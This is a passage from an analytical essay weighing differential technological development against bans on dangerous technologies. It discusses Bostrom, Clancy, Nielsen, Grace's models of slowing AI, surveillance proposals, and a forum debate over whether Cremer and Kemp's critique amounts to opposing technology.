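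| Assumption | Risk with the programme | Chance a ban needs |
|---|---|---|
| Programme affects only protection, failed ban changes nothing | 7.7% | 58% |
| Programme also brings the danger 1.5 years forward | 13.1% | 28% |
| Failed ban still delays the danger by two years | 7.7% | 32% |
| Failed ban delays protection by two years | 7.7% | 69% |
| Lasting ban loses benefits worth a twentieth of a catastrophe | 7.7% | 80% |

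The fourth row describes a badly drafted ban. If a law against dangerous work on viruses also stops vaccine research in the countries that obey it, and someone elsewhere develops the pathogen anyway, the gap is seven years instead of five. In the last row, the lost benefits matter so much because the programme already removes most of the risk. If those benefits were worth more than 7.7% of a catastrophe, even a ban that was certain to last would be the worse choice. This helps explain why a ban on AI is much harder to justify to most people than a ban on mirror bacteria.

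The record so far gives little reason to think that a ban on a very profitable technology would have a 58% chance of lasting success. A 28% or 32% chance is more plausible for a technology that few people want yet. So in the model, neither re-ordering nor a ban is better in general, and the result depends mostly on entanglement and on the effects of a failed ban.

It also treats the ban and the programme as alternatives, which they often aren't. A ban with only a 20% chance of success lowers the risk from 18.1% to 14.5% by itself, and to 6.2% together with the programme, provided that neither effort interferes with the other. People have to choose between them only where both need the same money, staff or political attention.

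The model assumes that a good defence is possible. Bostrom accepts that DTD alone is no solution where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or where attackers would keep the advantage even with fully developed technology. For such dangers, the programme in the first column may never produce anything that works, and people would need a lasting ban or some other control on use.

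### What it would cost to slow everything

In a report first published in 2023, Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to weigh the harms and benefits of the bluntest form of delay, a one-year pause in all science. The pause would leave later generations slightly poorer and shorter-lived. It would also postpone by a year what he calls the time of perils, when small groups could engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones.

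Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. Without the pause, each of them faces one more year of danger. If that year carries a probability d of death and each life has value U, the expected loss is 2dU. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The loss equals the gain when d is half the sum of these percentages, or about 0.2%. If the yearly danger is lower, the parent should prefer that science continue.

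His baseline model extends this to everyone alive now and later. He estimates that science takes an average of 74 years to benefit a typical person: 20 years to become technology in rich countries and 54 to spread across the world. After that lag, a one-year pause would cut economic growth from 1% to 0.75% for one year. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer useful, which makes distant benefits count for less.

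To estimate the size of the danger, he uses a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with a good record in short-term forecasting) debated with specialists. The table shows how many times more good the average dollar spent on science does in this model than a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Source of the estimate | Extra deaths per year in the time of perils | Benefit of science |
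|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 331 times |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 times |
| Specialists | 0.0385% | 239 times |
| Break-even | 0.1545% | 0 |

Even the specialists' estimate is only a quarter of the level at which stopping science would do more good than harm. In Clancy's preferred version of the model, the benefit is much lower, at about 70 times, but still far above zero.

The possibility of extinction makes the case for science much less clear. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of the model, someone who trusts the specialists and values humanity's future at more than a hundred years of present welfare would not want science to go faster. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would need to value the long-run future extremely highly to reach that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.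 The tournament had only 14 specialists in biosecurity, so neither set of forecasts is very reliable.

Clancy's estimate is a strong argument against slowing all of science to avoid ordinary pandemics, but neither Cremer and Kemp nor the supporters of DTD recommend that. It applies much less to a ban on one line of research, because most of the benefits in his model come from other research. It is more useful as a warning about broad rules, because the more a ban stops useful work along with the dangerous work, the closer the lost benefits come to those lost by pausing science altogether.

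### Who pays for protection

Speeding up a defensive technology does not require a treaty, but someone has to pay for it. Nielsen explains why markets fund defences well against some risks and badly against others. When several de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed, airlines and passengers could see the danger, and other manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. He calls this kind of feedback a safety loop. It works poorly when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, is hard to measure, or affects everyone a little.

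Catastrophic risks mostly have these features, and so does the upkeep of shared software. Millions of businesses depend on PHP, but Tom's Hardware reports that the foundation that maintains it has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The team had known about the underlying problem for two years. At first they weren't concerned about it, and later they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's software. A few more engineers would have cost very little compared with the emergency, during which 32 government services went offline in Britain alone, largely as a precaution.

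Nielsen suggests taxing products that create risk for others and perhaps putting the money into a fund for protective technology. He also mentions assurance contracts, in which people promise to contribute only if enough others do. A tax requires a government to act, so large protective programmes depend more on politics than the phrase "almost any funder" suggests. But one country can pass such a tax without waiting for its rivals, and the technology it funds may also protect people elsewhere.

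Nielsen is more favourable to bans than Bostrom was in 2002. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar, and he would include bans among the tools of DTD. Opponents of nuclear power never got a worldwide ban, but they probably made some kinds of reactor too expensive to develop. Nielsen concludes that a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public opinion. That would weaken Bostrom's doubt about banning profitable technologies, because opponents can also make a technology less profitable.

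### Slowing AI without a world government

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people worried about AI have been inconsistent in their ambition. They were willing to spend many years on the enormously difficult task of designing a safe superintelligence, but dismissed coordination to slow AI down as unrealistic. She has no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI down would be wise, but thinks the first guess should be that some probably would be, and that people should think hard before ruling them all out.

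She argues, in part, that slowing a technology takes many ordinary forms. Researchers can choose other work, laboratories can agree on when to pause, and governments can limit the supply of chips. She also includes moving money and talent from dangerous projects to safer ones, which she equates with DTD. People also coordinate without a treaty when they all see that something is bad for them, and her example is that people around the world eat hardly any sand.

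AI is much more tempting than sand, so she considers a simple race. Each side that builds uses one unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's ten. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses ten. The table shows one side's expected result.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Side refrains | 0 | −10 |
| Side builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by doing what the other does. If both refrain and each trusts the other to keep refraining, neither gains by building, so they need reassurance more than punishment. With these payoffs, a side should build whatever the other does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%.

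Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. In this game, a risk that low would produce an ordinary arms race. But she warns that the payoffs are made up and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If each side lost a hundred units in the disaster instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, and the researchers' estimates would lie on both sides of it. Whether rivals are in an arms race therefore depends on beliefs about risk, which evidence could change.

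Another of Grace's models supports speeding up protection even when a rival won't cooperate. One side races and spends nothing on safety. The other can either race too or put all its effort into safety research, though half the benefit of that research goes to the rival. In her example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and racing would give the second side an even chance of building advanced AI first. It still does best to give up the race completely, because it would be worse off winning with dangerous AI than losing to a rival whose AI is safer. The result depends on the rival actually using the research, and Grace says the models probably aren't very good.

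Grace's historical cases also show the harm that delay can do. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial diseases killed around 300,000 Americans a year. Grace uses the delay to argue that economic pressure to develop useful technologies is weaker than people think. That seems right, and the delay is also a reason to be careful about which technologies to slow down.

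### Surveillance as the price of strict enforcement

Some bans would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose, again with arbitrary numbers, that a thousand small groups could build a weapon capable of ending civilisation and that each has a 1% chance of trying in any year. Police who stopped 99% of attempts would still leave a 9.5% chance of catastrophe every year, and they would have to stop 99.99% to reduce that to 0.1%.

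*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes what such policing might involve. In what Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to an AI. The AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output. States would also need strong global governance, because one country that refused to take part could become a refuge for anyone wanting to build the weapon.

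Bostrom says that the possibility of black balls gives a pro tanto reason for better surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He does not say that governments should build such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. Even a system kept on standby would be a "turnkey totalitarianism", with some risk that somebody would activate it. Critics sometimes overlook these caveats. After a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the effective altruism forum, pointed them out, its writer admitted to some sloppy language.

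He still thinks waiting has its own dangers, since a surveillance system would take years to build and a new weapon might come with only days of warning. Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that those who would run the system often create the dangers themselves. The second point is particularly strong against a plan that relies on watching individuals, because the Soviet biological weapons programme was run by a government that already watched its citizens closely.

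Mass surveillance is also needed only for weapons that small groups can make from common materials. If a banned technology needs a reactor or an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch the buildings and leave most people alone. Temporarily delaying an easily made weapon would require the same surveillance as banning it, and governments might keep the surveillance after the delay ended. Bostrom suggests it may be prudent to start with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear. In biotechnology, companies could check who orders dangerous DNA, and laboratories could screen the people they hire. These measures would miss some attackers whom the Panopticon might catch, but they would intrude on far fewer people.

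## Whether rejecting the assumption means opposing technology

Some readers thought Cremer and Kemp wanted to stop far more than a few dangerous technologies. If so, anyone who accepted their criticism of differential technological development (DTD) would also have to accept a conclusion most people find unattractive. Readers argued about this in the comments on Cremer's forum post announcing the paper.

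### The exchange on the forum

The exchange began when an anonymous commenter complained that the paper covered too many topics, including "arguments for degrowth". Degrowth is the proposal that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less, mainly to protect the environment. A reader called Eevee asked where these arguments were, since the paper didn't mention economic growth.

One commenter replied that the paper seems to argue against technological progress, or at least to insinuate a case against it, and quoted several passages. In one, Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers often dismiss "regressing, relinquishing, or stopping the development of many technologies" as infeasible. In another, they doubt that anyone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality has a clear reason to abhor a distant future with no industry. The commenter found such a future abhorrent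 because it would mean a child and infant mortality rate of 48.6%, and thought it reasonable to read the paper as advocating degrowth.

The next person to reply accepted the point about industrialisation but took the other passages to be about specific technologies, such as artificial general intelligence. This person pointed out that many places ban government use of facial recognition, and do so to protect civil liberties, not to shrink the economy.

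The pseudonymous participant anonymousEA then objected that the degrowth reading confused criticism of "unitary and unstoppable technological progress" with opposition to all progress. Another participant replied that someone who finds a future without industry tolerable need not oppose all progress, but has very little progress left to support. That participant doubted that Cremer and Kemp had a view on the advances still possible without industry, such as better fishhooks. anonymousEA answered that a future without industry is defensible under some moral codes but not others, and that this was the point.

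### Four claims about progress

The commenters were arguing about several claims at once:

1. Technological progress has several possible paths.
2. People can stop some technologies.
3. People should stop some technologies.
4. People should stop all technologies.

Rejecting the claims that technological progress follows a single line and that it can't be stopped doesn't in itself mean opposing technology. Both are claims about fact, so rejecting them doesn't tell anyone what to do without an added value judgement.

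Even the first three claims together don't imply the fourth. Suppose that a country could get its electricity in several different ways, that biologists could and should agree never to make mirror bacteria, and that everyone should keep using vaccines. These suppositions are consistent, and they make the first three claims true and the fourth false.

If progress has several paths, it also makes little sense to ask whether somebody is for or against it. The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* (2024) illustrates this with two manifestos. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023, wants technology and markets to accelerate without end. The British writer Paul Kingsnorth, who co-wrote the "Dark Mountain Manifesto" in 2009, has declared himself "against progress" and defends a pre-industrial way of life. The essay compares them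 to two people turning the same dial in opposite directions, because both treat modern civilisation as one thing that moves along a single path.

Suppose one country spends ten years improving its vaccines but not its missiles, and another improves its missiles but not its vaccines. Neither country is ahead in both technologies, so preferring to live in the first doesn't make someone for or against progress. To say which country has progressed more, one would have to decide how much a better vaccine is worth compared with a better missile. People who ask whether someone is for or against progress usually skip that judgement.

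The essay takes from the philosopher Robert Spaemann the related point that we can tell whether someone has made progress only if we know what they are trying to do. Builders make progress on a house by getting closer to finishing it, while a pianist makes progress by playing better, even without ever mastering a particular sonata. The essay criticizes Andreessen for wanting technology to advance life without explaining towards what.

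It can make sense to ask whether science as a whole is beneficial. Clancy modeled whether a year's pause in all science would do more harm than good, and he got a definite answer. But that answer is about the average effect of many kinds of research, so someone can think science is good overall and still want biologists not to run a particular experiment.

### If technologies cannot be separated

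Defenders of the degrowth reading could have made a stronger argument than any they gave on the forum. If von Neumann was right that useful and harmful techniques are too intertwined to keep apart for long, a lasting ban on one technology would have to cover many others. People who call for the first ban may be committed to the rest without realising it.

A ban on one technology can restrict others. People lose whatever depends on the banned technology, as they would lose nuclear power if nobody could use fission. Governments may also have to ban earlier steps that make the dangerous technology easy to develop. If any laboratory could assemble a mirror bacterium from parts it could buy, an effective ban would have to restrict the parts, and perhaps the methods for making them.

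Some bans restrict more work beyond their target than others. Controls on enriched uranium have not stopped universities from teaching nuclear physics or power companies from running reactors. A ban on the most advanced AI would probably affect more outside work, because companies train it on the same kinds of chips that scientists use for other research.

However, if banning one technology also blocks many others, that is mainly a harm to weigh against the ban's benefit. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that preventing a certain weapon is worth 50 and that each useful technology lost along with it is worth 1. If the ban blocks ten useful technologies, its net value is 40. If it blocks 200, it does more harm than good, and someone with the same values should oppose it. The argument from inseparability therefore works only against people who would stop the weapon however many useful technologies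 were lost.

People who see technology as an inseparable whole also draw opposite conclusions from that view. The anarchist writer David Watson complains in *Against the Megamachine* that people are expected to discuss only particular technologies and never "technology as a totality". He opposes that totality, while Andreessen celebrates what he calls the "techno-capital machine". If technologies must be accepted or refused together, someone who dislikes most of them has a reason to refuse them all. Someone who thinks progress can take several paths has less reason to do so, and rejecting the single-line claim therefore removes a premise that outright opponents of technology need.

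Inseparability causes a different problem for Cremer and Kemp. They count the links between technologies against DTD, but if technologies are more closely linked, a ban on a dangerous one would also stop a larger number of useful ones. They could answer that some dangerous technologies are easy to isolate. That is probably true, but supporters of DTD could then delay those technologies while they build defences.

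### What the paper supports

Cremer and Kemp's suggestion that people could build defences against asteroids without also developing every dangerous invention is the clearest evidence that they don't oppose technology as such. Such defences require substantial new technology. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission required rockets, cameras and computers, but not engineered viruses or superintelligence.

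Even technology for defending against asteroids can be dangerous. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that whoever can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push one towards it. A telescope that finds dangerous asteroids is far harder to misuse. Cremer and Kemp's suggestion is therefore reasonable, but it would require the same careful sorting of technologies that they doubt supporters of DTD can do.

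Cremer and Kemp's doubt that humanity needs anything beyond current technologies to survive gives more support to the accusation that they oppose technology. Someone who shared this doubt might conclude that people could safely stop inventing things. But Cremer and Kemp were answering Ord's warning about a complete halt, and they could doubt that a halt would be fatal without calling for one. Current technologies also include factories, power stations and computers, so a society that relied on them alone would still be industrial.

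They also call it dangerous to think that "all technological progress must continue at all costs". Rejecting that opinion only requires thinking that some progress may stop.

In the passage on industrialisation, Cremer and Kemp question Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as one. Cremer and Kemp object that he doesn't explain why agriculture, cities, writing and states should make humanity more likely to reach its potential. They think the answer depends on what a person values, so the definition is less neutral than it looks. Raising this objection is not the same as recommending life without industry, since someone can believe such a life could be good and still want an industrial one.

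Still, the passage's ethical argument is weak, as the commenter who mentioned child mortality explained. In pre-industrial societies, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. People who care about freedom or equality have an obvious reason to find that terrible, so calling their objection unclear is odd.

The 48.6% figure may be too high for a society that gave up industry but kept its knowledge. People can wash their hands, boil water and vaccinate against smallpox without much machinery, and Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796. But roughly half the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which takes large factories to produce. Ending industry would therefore cause famine unless the population first became much smaller. Cremer and Kemp don't discuss any of this.

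Their tone also helps explain the suspicion. They warn that space settlement could lead to an arms race, that human enhancement could create a biological caste system, and that advances in the life sciences could produce easily misused technologies. They write little about what anyone would gain from these, and they speak of stopping "many" technologies without listing them. A reader could fairly conclude that they are wary of much modern technology.

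However, Cremer wrote in the forum post that she and Kemp don't hate transhumanism and personally agree with some facets of it, which would be strange if they opposed technology. She also denied that they had taken a position on degrowth, and the paper mentions GDP only as something experts struggle to forecast a year ahead.

The two critics want citizens to help decide which risks to take, through deliberative assemblies and other democratic procedures. This proposal gives more reason to expect broad restrictions than anything they write about industrialisation. They present the public's caution as an advantage, and mention that many people think citizens are far too risk-averse about genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. If those people are right, assemblies might block useful technologies as well as dangerous ones. But assemblies might also approve most of the technologies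 they considered, so the proposal doesn't amount to opposing technology either.

### What people have wanted to stop

Long before this dispute, people who wanted to stop particular technologies were accused of opposing technology in general. The standard example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s and whose name is now an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology. A post in The New Atlantis argues that neither the Luddites nor the textile barons were simply for or against technology. According to the post, the Luddites wanted simpler technology that gave workers more control, while the barons wanted technology that saved money.

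The post responds to Kelly's claim of a moral obligation to increase the power and presence of technology in the world by asking whether just any technology would do. The history supports this reply, although it is more complicated than the post suggests. The Nottinghamshire knitters themselves worked on stocking frames, a machine invented more than two centuries earlier. They mainly broke the frames of employers who paid too little or made shoddy goods, and often left other frames alone.

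A more recent case is Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. In a passage quoted in a news report on the website of IATP, an agricultural policy institute, he wrote that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", or limiting the development of overly dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, and thought scientists would have to adopt strict codes of ethics to make verification possible.

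Joy's precedent was narrower than the fields he wanted to limit. The United States gave up one kind of weapon, and American biologists continued nearly all their other work. Genetic engineering was already supplying diabetics with insulin in 2000, so giving up the whole field would have done a lot of harm. Whether Joy's proposal was selective depends on where scientists would have drawn the line within each field.

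Joy's critics mostly attacked his proposal as unworkable. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil argued that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called "global relinquishment" obviously unrealistic, meaning that everyone in the world would have to limit the particular technologies Joy had singled out. Although Kurzweil believed the developments were inevitable, he later accepted a narrower version of relinquishment. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he supported "fine-grained relinquishment", such as an agreement not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

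Degrowth writers want to limit production, which is different from limiting technology. Parrique (2025), in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, defends degrowth against Susskind's book on economic growth, and one of their main disagreements is whether an economy can grow forever on a finite planet. Technology can improve while production falls. For example, if better methods let people produce 2% more per hour and they work 3% fewer hours, output falls by about 1%. Some degrowth writers distrust large technical systems, but many want more solar panels and trains. Even if Cremer and Kemp had argued for degrowth, that alone would not show that they opposed technology.

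People can want to stop one technology without opposing technology in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, are a strong example. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want an international halt. The 2025 statement against superintelligence had the same target. Yudkowsky is also a transhumanist who has supported research into making people more intelligent so that they could solve such problems. He shares many of the hopes of the techno-utopian approach but rejects its claim that nobody can stop AI.

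In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find a similar combination in a text by MIRI. The institute wants countries to jointly halt or strictly regulate AI development and prepare an "off switch", but according to the paper it also thinks AI could be a powerful force for good if properly aligned. Oldenburg and Papyshev contrast MIRI with the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends refusing harmful systems even when engineers could build them.

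Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all represent ways of thinking that treat technology's course as predetermined. This fits poorly with their findings. MIRI would not campaign for a halt unless it thought people could bring one about, and the researchers write that DAIR does not imagine AI as inevitable. They also examined only one text from each group, which is not much evidence about whole movements.

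A ban with a single target can still affect a lot of other work. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A university that used more than eight to study the climate would have to accept inspectors, which is a real burden but very different from giving up computers.

The table compares these positions. Kingsnorth comes closest to the fourth claim, but even the manifesto he co-wrote accepts the use of keyboards by people with "soil under their fingernails".

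| Who | What they would stop | What they would keep or develop |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites in Nottinghamshire | Frames used for low pay or shoddy goods | Other stocking frames |
| Joy | The most dangerous work in three fields | Most other technology |
| Parrique and other degrowth writers | Continued growth of production | Varies, often clean energy |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence and work that leads to it | Nearly everything else |
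| Cremer and Kemp | Whatever a democratic process rejects, perhaps advanced AI | Defences against natural disasters, among other things |
| Kingsnorth | Most of industrial civilisation | Small-scale, pre-industrial ways of working |
| Andreessen | No technology | Technology in general, as fast as possible |

Most people would want to stop some things on this list and keep others. Whether a position is too restrictive depends on what it would stop and what people would lose.

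### The same charge against supporters of DTD

People who recommend DTD face the same accusation from accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Andreessen's manifesto describes a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society in the name of what he calls "zombie ideas". These include existential risk, as The New Atlantis points out, along with the precautionary principle and degrowth. He also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder.

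By that standard, Bostrom is an enemy of progress because he wants defences to come before dangerous technologies. Yet he wanted superintelligence early, and Cremer and Kemp criticise him for being too attached to technological progress. If Andreessen counts both Bostrom and the degrowth writers as enemies of progress, readers can learn very little from that label about what either would do.

Andreessen has a serious argument that delay does harm. If AI would lead to a cure for a common cancer, people would die because of a one-year delay. But whether the delay is justified depends on how much risk it removes, and calling the other side hostile to progress doesn't settle that. Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* partly in reply to Andreessen's manifesto, and still called himself an optimist while favouring defensive technologies.

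Milder versions of the charge are common. The Daily Economy's *The Radicalization of Modern Tech Criticism* calls critics who want slower innovation "neo-Luddite" and warns that they would bring about a true dystopia if they succeeded. But it grants that critics have sometimes tempered society's irrational enthusiasm for certain innovations. Someone who asks for a moratorium on one kind of experiment is trying to do roughly the same thing.

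Critics of technology have complained for decades about being dismissed as its opponents. A report on technology criticism in the Columbia Journalism Review opens by reprinting a passage in which the political theorist Langdon Winner says that everyone understands that a literary critic has a positive purpose, but people often dismiss a critic of technology as "antitechnology". The report also finds, however, that much technology criticism is negative and lacks a constructive agenda, and it recommends that critics offer alternatives.

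Supporters of DTD can follow that advice more easily than Cremer and Kemp, because half of the DTD proposal is to speed up technologies such as vaccines and better DNA screening. Cremer and Kemp could have avoided much of the argument on the forum by naming a few more technologies they wanted people to develop.
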